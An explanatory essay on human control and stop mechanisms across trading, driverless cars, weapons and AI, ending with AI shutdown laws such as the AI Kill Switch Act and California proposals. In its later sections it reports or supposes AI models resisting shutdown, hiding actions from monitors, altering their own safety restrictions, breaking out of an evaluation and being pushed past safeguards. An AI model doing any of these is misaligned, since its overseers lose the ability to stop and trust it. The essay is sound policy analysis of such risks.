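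Stopping the orders did not end the loss, because Knight still held the positions. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount.

### The rule that was already in force

Knight was subject to a rule written to prevent this kind of accident. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) sets out the market access rule, which the SEC adopted six months after an earlier market scare. A broker connected to an exchange must have controls that block mistaken or duplicate orders, and orders above preset financial limits, before they reach the market. With limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker can't rely on customers to check their own orders. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

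The rule and the automatic limits it requires are both indirect control. The SEC also interpreted the rule as requiring emergency procedures for staff, which would have made direct control easier. Knight's limits and procedures were both inadequate.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that it complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake, but nobody at Knight had noticed it.

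Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Managers changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but they did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. When a rule lets each firm study its own risks, its effectiveness depends on how widely the firm looks for them.

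Knight paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The payment was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so a broker deciding whether to buy better controls had more reason to fear such a loss than a penalty from the regulator. Knight bore most of the cost, but other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

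The market access rule was still in force in July 2025, when the SEC proposed extending the rule's record-keeping requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

The European Union is more explicit about the stop button. Under RTS 6, a regulation on algorithmic trading that has applied since January 2018, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. That second requirement might have helped Knight more, because its staff could not quickly work out where the positions were coming from. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed completed trades, and the router would have kept sending new orders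 until someone stopped it too.

### The five-second pause

The earlier scare was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell about 1,000 points in minutes and then largely recovered. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official investigation. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

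The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent as many contracts each minute as had been traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

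The program was a feedback loop that relied on the wrong measurement, trading volume. High volume suggested there were willing buyers, but orders to buy had fallen from $6 billion that morning to $58 million. Within the previous year, the same fund had made a sale at least as large over five hours, using both manual and automatic trading. A person handling part of the sale could have slowed down when the price fell, though the earlier sale also took place on a calmer day.

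At 2:45:28, CME Group's futures exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. This mechanism triggers when waiting orders would otherwise push the price beyond a set range and set off many more sales (IFM, 2011). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed none. Buyers returned and prices began to rise.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with making the recovery possible. One event can't prove this, since prices might have turned at that moment anyway. But the fund's program kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on the fund stopping, which gives the claim some support. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a regulators' advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news.

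The pause covered only the futures. A second crisis began in ordinary shares at about 2:45 and lasted until roughly 3 p.m. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically, and their staff had to work out whether the prices on their screens were real. Some firms returned to manual trading but could handle only a few shares at a time. With so few buyers left, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

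Each firm had a good reason to stop its own computers, but the harm came from many firms stopping at once while the market stayed open. An exchange-wide pause avoids this because nobody can trade against the few people who remain. Regulators soon introduced five-minute pauses in trading a large company's shares if their price moved 10 per cent in five minutes, and later replaced these pauses with limits on the prices at which a share may trade.

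### Halting a whole market

American exchanges can also stop trading in all shares. Under NYSE rules, trading halts for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. These two halts can be triggered only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent threshold triggered four halts in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The scheme was then still a pilot, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) approved a permanent version.

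More recently, South Korea's exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on 29 July 2026 after its main share index fell by more than 8 per cent, as The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports. It was the eighth such halt that year. Investors were selling semiconductor shares because they doubted that technology companies' spending on AI would pay off. A 20-minute halt gives them time to think but doesn't resolve that doubt. A pause probably helps most when prices are falling because buyers have had no time to react, as in May 2010.

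A badly chosen threshold can worsen a fall in prices. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on the first day of trading and again three days later, when it was open for less than half an hour. Once prices neared a limit, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped. The authorities abandoned the scheme that week.

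### Who can stop a driverless car

A market can halt trading for 15 minutes with little risk to anyone's life, but a driverless car that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance or cause a crash. Whoever controls the car therefore also has to decide where it should stop. Several people and organisations share this job, and some act much faster than others.

| Means of control | Who uses it | Usual speed | Main weakness |
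|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | A person in the driver's seat | A second or two, if alert | Long uneventful drives dull attention |
| Remote operator | The company's staff | Seconds, or minutes in a queue | Many cars may need help together |
| Permit | A state authority | Days or weeks after an incident | The authority depends on the company for evidence |
| Recall | The manufacturer, sometimes under regulatory pressure | Days for software, months for parts | Someone must first find the fault |

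American states began with different rules on who had to control a driverless car. Firlej and Taeihagh, reviewing the rules up to 2018, found that Illinois and Connecticut required a driver who was ready to take over, but neither specified which tasks the driver had to perform or when. California accepted a remote operator, whom the manufacturer could hire through another company. Florida and Arizona allowed cars with nobody at the controls. States that did not require a driver usually required the car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if something failed, for example by pulling over and stopping.

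A safety driver may add little protection to a driverless car. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had prevented the software from braking hard in an emergency. The company relied on direct control by the driver, yet had not designed the software to alert her.

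Pulling over usually makes the street safer, but it can also be the wrong response. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, so the car then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her further.

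California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the software. The suspension came too late to help the injured woman, but it kept passengers and pedestrians away from cars with the same fault while Cruise corrected it. The loss of trust also affected Cruise's operations in other states, where California had no authority.

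### When every car asks for help

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different problem, faced by remote operators. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stalled at junctions. Waymo's remote staff normally provide information a car requests, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car drives itself.

Waymo said its cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars asked at once that requests piled up and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next day. It later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed with less help.

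Such a queue can form suddenly. Suppose ten operators can each answer two requests a minute, and the cars normally send five a minute in total, so the company seems to have four times the staff it needs. If a power cut raises the total to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute, and after 15 minutes a new request waits 30 minutes for an answer. Because one event can confuse every car at once, the company can't rely on average demand to decide how many operators it needs.

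Software recalls can reach a whole fleet quickly, but cars running identical software can repeat a mistake even sooner. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged how it would move. Waymo updated its fleet by mid-January and filed a recall covering 444 cars in February. Although the repair was already complete, the recall put the fault on the public record.

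American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so the federal regulator usually acts after a fault appears. States control access to their roads. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering cars to the public, and a company needs further permission to charge passengers.

Since July 2026 a California law, AB 1777, has also given people outside the company faster ways to act. Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can send the company an electronic message closing an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The official's order is indirect control, but it could take effect faster than many attempts at direct control. It would still depend on the company's systems being able to move every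 car out during a power cut.

### Why policy kept human judgment for weapons

Firlej and Taeihagh found that US policy had taken opposite positions on cars and weapons. In 2018 the Department of Transportation wrote in its guidance that federal vehicle rules would no longer assume a human driver and that the word "driver" could include an automated system. In Directive 3000.09 of 2012, the Department of Defense required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

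The difference comes partly from what each department wanted a person to do. In a car, the human driver was a temporary safeguard against unreliable technology, and the states that Firlej and Taeihagh studied cared more about safe cars than about keeping a person involved. If the software becomes safer than the driver, there is no longer a reason to have a driver. In war, someone also has to decide whether an attack is lawful, which better aim does not settle. For instance, they have to judge whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

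The Directive nevertheless avoided the phrase "human control", which American officials thought could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. A US delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons argued that operators who reflexively approve every strike exercise little judgment, even if they control every part of the weapon. The delegation also said that people can exercise judgment through automation. Whether that works depends on how well the people who set up the automation can foresee where it will operate.

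### Testing a weapon and ending its attack

The 2012 Directive combined checks before use with a way to end an attack. Before the armed forces could use an autonomous weapon, military lawyers had to review whether a treaty banned it, whether its normal use would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it was inherently indiscriminate. Engineers also had to check its hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions.

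During use, the weapon had to complete its attack within the time its commander intended. If it couldn't, it had to break off or ask an operator for further input. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search for enemy radar for 20 minutes because friendly forces will arrive after that. If it finds nothing by then, it must not keep searching. Firlej and Taeihagh call this "finger on the button" control, but the term covers both direct control, where an operator ends the attack, and an automatic stop, where the weapon breaks off at the time limit.

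In cases of "urgent military operational need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the testing and the requirement on ending attacks. The Directive did not define "urgent". Only the legal review was compulsory, and waiving the tests would have weakened it, because lawyers rely on test results to judge whether a weapon can tell a tank from a bus.

Even full testing had limits. A 2013 Pentagon plan said existing test sites had been adequate for systems with "very limited autonomous capabilities". Software that learns from experience may behave differently after the test, and engineers can't try every situation it might meet.

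The Department of Defense revised the Directive in January 2023. According to Wood (2026), a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, the new version requires that these weapons be readily understandable to trained operators, show their status clearly, and have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The 2012 version had nearly the same requirements. The revision kept a waiver for urgent military need, which still does not apply to the legal review.

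### Seconds to decide

Air-defence systems show how hard it is to preserve human judgment in practice. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) explains that armed forces began automating these systems in the 1960s because people reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. At least 89 countries now have an air-defence system. Operators often have only a couple of seconds to authorise or override an attack.

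Automation left operators with a smaller but harder job. They may have almost nothing to do for hours, then suddenly have to judge a target that the machine identified by a method they don't fully understand. Bode's research covers three airliners that air-defence crews shot down, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two cases in which forces in Iraq fired on their own side in 2003. She finds that problems in how people interacted with machines contributed to such failures. Each accident also had other causes, so the cases don't show that fully manual systems would have done better.

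Bode concludes that governments, by continuing to use these systems, have come to accept a very weak form of control as normal, even though they say that people must control the use of force. On this view, practice can change the meaning of an official principle while the principle itself stays the same.

Outsiders also struggle to tell how much control people have. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small attack drone, without human supervision. Its Turkish manufacturer replied that an operator carried out every mission, but it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". If a software setting determines whether a person is involved, inspecting the drone afterwards may not reveal how someone used it.

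Wood argues that control does not always require a person who can step in. He says a commander who chooses the target type, the area and the duration can control a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. He compares this to a thermostat that he can set only in the morning. If he forgets that a sick colleague is visiting and the room becomes too cold, he is at fault, and the thermostat was still under his control.

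The argument is strong for a weapon that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. It is weaker in a city, where a school bus may enter the area after the launch, too late for the commander to consider it. Wood also assumes that governments and manufacturers are trying to obey the law. That assumption is reasonable for studying what the law should require, but a treaty needs to work even when some of them aren't trying to obey it.

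Countries have discussed such a treaty at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. Wood reports that by 2025 their expert group had replaced "meaningful human control", which some states considered too political, with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The new wording allows different controls for a ship's missile defences and a drone over a city, but doesn't specify them. The group's mandate was to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding, and to report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a stricter text.

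### Lessons for general-purpose AI

Some of this experience transfers easily to AI agents. Knight's engineers needed permission to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, and so does anyone responsible for an agent that is sending thousands of messages a minute. Staffing is a similar problem, because if hundreds of companies use agents built on one model, a confusing event could make all the agents ask for human help at once, as Waymo's cars did. A company that halts its agents also needs to know whether its competitors are halting theirs, because customers may have nowhere to go if every bank switches off its fraud protection in the same hour.

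Automatic limits are harder to copy. An exchange can halt trading after a 7 per cent fall because everyone agrees on the price, but no comparable number measures the harm done by a general-purpose agent that writes code, answers email and books travel. A developer can limit how much money the agent spends or how many files it deletes. Those limits would stop a rapid series of mistakes like Knight's, but they would not stop the agent from sending one email that reveals a patient's diagnosis.

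Testing also covers less of what a general-purpose model will do, because people give it tasks that its developers never considered. A driverless car only has to drive, on roads that engineers can map, and a citywide power cut still caused trouble. Military experience is a closer comparison than trading, since the legality of an attack depends on context and the Pentagon doubted it could test learning software even for a narrow range of missions.

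The largest difference is that outsiders can more easily step in when a trading firm or driverless car causes trouble than when an AI agent does. Every order Knight sent had to pass through an exchange or another trading venue, so the NYSE could see the problem in minutes and disconnect the firm from its market. Police can find a driverless car that is blocking a street. But an AI agent may act through dozens of websites, each of which receives only a few harmless-looking requests. Often only the company running the model can see the whole pattern, and if a user has downloaded the model and runs it privately, there may be no company watching.

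## Laws that require an off switch or a human overseer

If only the company running a model can stop it in time, everyone else depends on that company having an off switch and using it. Lawmakers can require both. A general rule is itself indirect control, but it creates direct control when it requires someone to build the technical means, obliges someone to use them, and specifies who may give the order.

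Human oversight can fail if a system has no off switch, or if it is unclear who should use the switch and when. Knight Capital's engineers could have disconnected their router from the market, but nobody had told them when to do so. A bank employee who must supervise a fraud agent can do little if the software has no stop button. If it has one, but she thinks only her manager may press it and he thinks the decision is hers, the agent will keep freezing accounts while they work out who should stop it.

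### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. From December 2027 it will cover the bank's loan tool, though probably not its fraud agent. If a loan officer oversees the loan tool, the developer must supply it in a form that lets her do the following.

| What the overseer must be able to do | At the bank |
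|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | She knows the tool does badly with self-employed applicants, and can see that refusals have doubled since Monday |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Her training and her screen remind her that she may be agreeing out of habit |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 40 means a 40 per cent chance of default, not fortieth place out of 100 |
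| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She lends to a nurse whom the tool refused |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | She presses a stop button, and waiting applications go to staff |

Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a street camera with a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

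The Act divides the work between developer and deployer. The developer can build oversight measures into the tool, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must describe these measures in the instructions. Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to follow those instructions and to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use of the tool and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay.

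So the software company has to supply the stop button, and the bank has to assign someone who is authorized to press it. If the instructions require ten minutes of review for each refusal and the bank allows two, the bank has broken the law. If they require only that a trained person review refusals, it is much harder to show that two minutes is too few.

Article 14 doesn't require the loan officer to review every refusal, or the bank to show that she catches mistakes. The bank could give her all five abilities and still assign her 300 applications a day, which may be too many to check carefully. The law requires the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which lets a small lender and a hospital make different arrangements but could also permit weak ones. It is sensible for the law to name automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily make someone less prone to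 it. A technical standard could partly address these problems by requiring deployers to test whether their overseers catch known mistakes.

A large company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For general-purpose models, the Act also gives the European Commission a power closer to a shutdown order. The Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

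### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let a cabinet secretary order a shutdown. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July 2026, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as a co-sponsor. It is not law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

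The bill covers a company that operates a covered AI system or something that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or a similar connection, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A system is covered if its development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If those prices halve, a developer can use twice as much computing power before the bill applies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would therefore have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

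CISA would also have to write a rule requiring these companies to maintain the technical means to:

- stop a model's inference, the process by which it produces output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the model down.

In writing the rule, CISA must consider requiring a graduated set of responses to a credible risk, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. It only has to consider these points, so the final rule could require little more than the four basic abilities. Oddly, the binding rule is due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards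 on how to shut a model down.

### Covered incidents

The government could give an emergency order only after a "covered incident", and the bill lists four kinds. The first is when a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The second is when a model acts in a way that its developer or operator did not intend and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The third is when a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

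Only the second kind requires serious harm, and the last kind is broad enough to include minor events. If the bank's agent closed a customer's complaint because it had learned to keep the number of open complaints low, it would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. Nobody would want a national shutdown over that, and the main protection against one is the requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident.

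However, all four kinds exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during what the company called an internal evaluation, as Roll Call reports in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and officials could spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about what it covers.

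### The order, the appeal and the fine

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security may determine that an incident has occurred and order the company to act. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records so that a shutdown would not destroy the model or the evidence. It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA then checks compliance, through an audit or inspection if necessary, and the Secretary of Homeland Security reports to Congress.

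The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The order stays in force throughout. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

Keeping the order in force during an objection makes sense if the model is dangerous, because otherwise a company could keep it running for a week just by objecting. But if the Secretary is wrong, the company and its customers lose the use of the model for that week, and the official who gave the order is the first to hear the objection. A court might suspend the order sooner, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

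A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the $500 million threshold, a company earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the larger fine could soon ruin it. A company that takes in $50 billion a year earns about $137 million a day, enough to cover the larger daily fine in three and a half hours. For that company, the threat of a lawsuit may matter more, because the Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General and a judge could punish managers who ignored an injunction.

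Under the bill, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to test their stop buttons, since they can admit a fault and fix it without being penalized. The grace period could also leave a powerful model without a working stop button for a month.

According to Roll Call, Lieu supports the bill because AI systems can "go rogue" and "even resist human intervention", so the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting them down. Moran said AI should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

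In September, two months after Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI's automatic stop failed, which supports Steinhauser's point. A drill might have exposed the fault earlier. The bill requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability, but it directs CISA to check a shutdown only after an emergency order.

### When the model behind the bank's agent goes off

Suppose the software company built the bank's fraud agent on a frontier model rented from a larger developer. The Secretary determines that the model has been hiding its actions from the developer's monitoring while working for a shipping firm, and orders the developer to shut the model down. The bill covers the developer, but not the software company, whose revenue is too low, or the bank, which doesn't offer the model to anyone else.

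The bank's agent stops because the model no longer responds, though nothing has gone wrong at the bank. The developer only has to notify users as far as practicable, so staff may learn why from an error message. The bank can't petition the Secretary because the bill gives that right only to the developer. If the developer petitions on Wednesday at noon and the Secretary takes the full five days, the answer comes the following Monday. In a normal week, the agent freezes about 4,100 accounts with real fraud.

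The bank has several possible fallbacks, and each requires preparation.

| Fallback | What the bank needs beforehand | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the model | An agreement that the developer will keep it available | The order may cover it too |
| A rival developer's model | A contract, and tests on the bank's own cases | Other banks switch to it the same afternoon and overload it |
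| Simple rules and staff | A written rule and enough trained people | Honest customers wait longer for their payments |

The last is the crudest and probably the most dependable. The bank might delay every transfer above $1,000 to a new recipient until an employee checks it. Ten employees spending three minutes on each transfer can check 1,600 in an eight-hour day. If the rule delays 4,000 transfers a day, the bank needs 15 more employees or a higher limit, and it is better to find that out in a drill.

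The bank also has to deal with unfinished work, such as accounts that the agent has frozen without yet texting the customers. A list of unfinished cases, stored outside the agent, would let staff telephone these customers the same day.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have exit strategies in case they lose an outside technology service that supports critical or important functions. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, recommends that companies go further by recording who can disable each important AI system, how long that takes and what else stops working, and then testing the procedure.

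A narrower order would avoid these problems for the bank. If the developer can suspend the shipping firm's account, or stop the model from using the tools it misused there, the bank's fraud agent can keep working. Whether that is safe depends on why the model hid its actions. The problem would be limited to the shipping firm if that firm's instructions caused it. But if the model learned to hide its actions in training, it could do the same at the bank.

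### A shutdown under existing powers

The US government has already caused a shutdown without a kill-switch law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them.

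The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access. The same could happen under Lieu's bill, because a company may be able to suspend any account without knowing which accounts belong to the people an order concerns.

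The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the episode showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the argument. Lieu's bill would provide part of that framework, including a list of triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court.

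But the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. Researchers finding a way around a model's safeguards is not in itself a covered incident, because this can happen without the model hiding anything or resisting a shutdown. The bill would also leave export controls unchanged, so officials who could not meet its conditions might still use those controls instead. Its protections for companies would therefore apply only when the government chose to act under the bill.

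### California returns to the idea

California's legislature passed SB 1047 two years before Lieu's bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant ending the training and halting every copy the developer controlled.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. During work on the successor bill, SB 53, a legislative committee proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) stressed that this would not require them to be able to do so.

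After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom took up the idea again. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) links the change to public alarm. An executive order of 18 September gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, with advice from outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the proposals were to include a kill switch for frontier models and ongoing checks by an independent organisation that the switch works. The order could direct state agencies, but imposing these requirements on companies would take a new law.

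The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a system itself. Developers would also have to show they can shut a model down, an advance check that Lieu's bill lacks. The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

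The demonstration's reliability would depend largely on who watches it. Rif Saurous of METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, told a state senate hearing that auditors want to keep working with AI companies, which puts them under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms. An auditor who reports that a company's stop button failed the test may lose that company's business. The recommendations are that the state license auditors and consider choosing which auditor examines each company.

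Xavier Becerra had not committed to Newsom's requirements as a candidate for governor in September, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). In November, as governor-elect, he called the recommendations a starting point and promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he intends to move quickly once he takes office in January.

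On 1 December Newsom said he planned to issue another executive order the following week so that agencies can prepare for bills that have not yet passed. A law passed in a special session could take effect immediately. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, thinks Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call a special session, because the new legislature takes office only on 7 December. For now, California companies have no legal duty to build the off switch required by the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

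### Who may give the order, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals are dangerously unclear about who gives the order, what it shuts off, and when it is justified. This criticism applies to some proposals more than others. Lieu's bill, for instance, is clear about who gives the order but much less clear about how strong the evidence must be.

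| Rule | Who may order a stop | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the loan tool | The bank's overseer, or a national authority | The overseer's judgment, or a risk to health, safety or rights |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to sensitive technology |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred |
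| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |

The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a plan called the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Bureau of AI reports that the plan would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". It points out that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" sets a measurable threshold, so an official would have to interpret it under pressure. California's report may help officials do this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised its detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, but lawmakers have not yet made that guidance law.

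Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The bill would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics said this would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. Anthropic had seen the harm a loose standard can do when it lost access to its customers in June on much weaker grounds, and it also had a commercial interest in a strict standard.

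A law that allows a shutdown only after harm has occurred can allow it too late, while one that requires only a possibility of harm could justify shutting down almost any model. Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model will cause $1 billion of damage tomorrow, so the expected damage is $50 million. A full shutdown that costs the model's users $200 million would do more harm than good on average. But if the developer can stop the model from running code, and this costs users $20 million and reduces the expected damage by 80 per cent, or $40 million, it is worth doing.

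With these figures, the partial measure remains better than a full shutdown until the chance of disaster exceeds 90 per cent. That threshold would change if lives were at risk, or if it was uncertain whether the partial measure would work. Officials would also rarely know the probability this precisely. But the example shows why the evidence required should depend on how drastic the order is. An official should need much less evidence to suspend one account than to switch off a model that thousands of businesses use.

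The company holds most of the evidence. Lieu's bill gives a developer 15 days to report a covered incident, but OpenAI's September incident lasted under three hours, so a government order could not have ended it sooner. Government orders are more useful when a danger continues for days, or when a company sees the danger but won't act because stopping would cost it too much. California's proposal targets the second case. But the state can use this power only if it knows the company is refusing to act, and it may learn that only from a report or from an employee who speaks out.

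### What exactly goes off

"Shut down the model" could mean closing the public service, stopping the copies the developer's staff use, or ending the training of the next version. SB 1047 explicitly included training, while Lieu's bill mentions inference and shutdown but not training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces output while it learns, so an order to stop inference would probably stop that kind of training too. It might not stop earlier stages of training, in which a model learns from existing text.

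Halting a model also leaves its past work in place. Suppose the bank's agent wrote a small program last week that freezes any account receiving more than five payments an hour, and scheduled it to run every night. The program runs without the model, so it would keep freezing accounts after the shutdown. The bank's staff might not look for it because they believe the agent is off.

A model that resists shutdown would be a harder problem. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock people out. A stop button that runs on those servers would then be useless. A better one would work through separate equipment with separate passwords, perhaps by cutting power or network connections. Lieu's bill requires the ability to shut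 a model down but doesn't require the mechanism to be independent of the model, though CISA could add this in its rule.

### Misuse of the power

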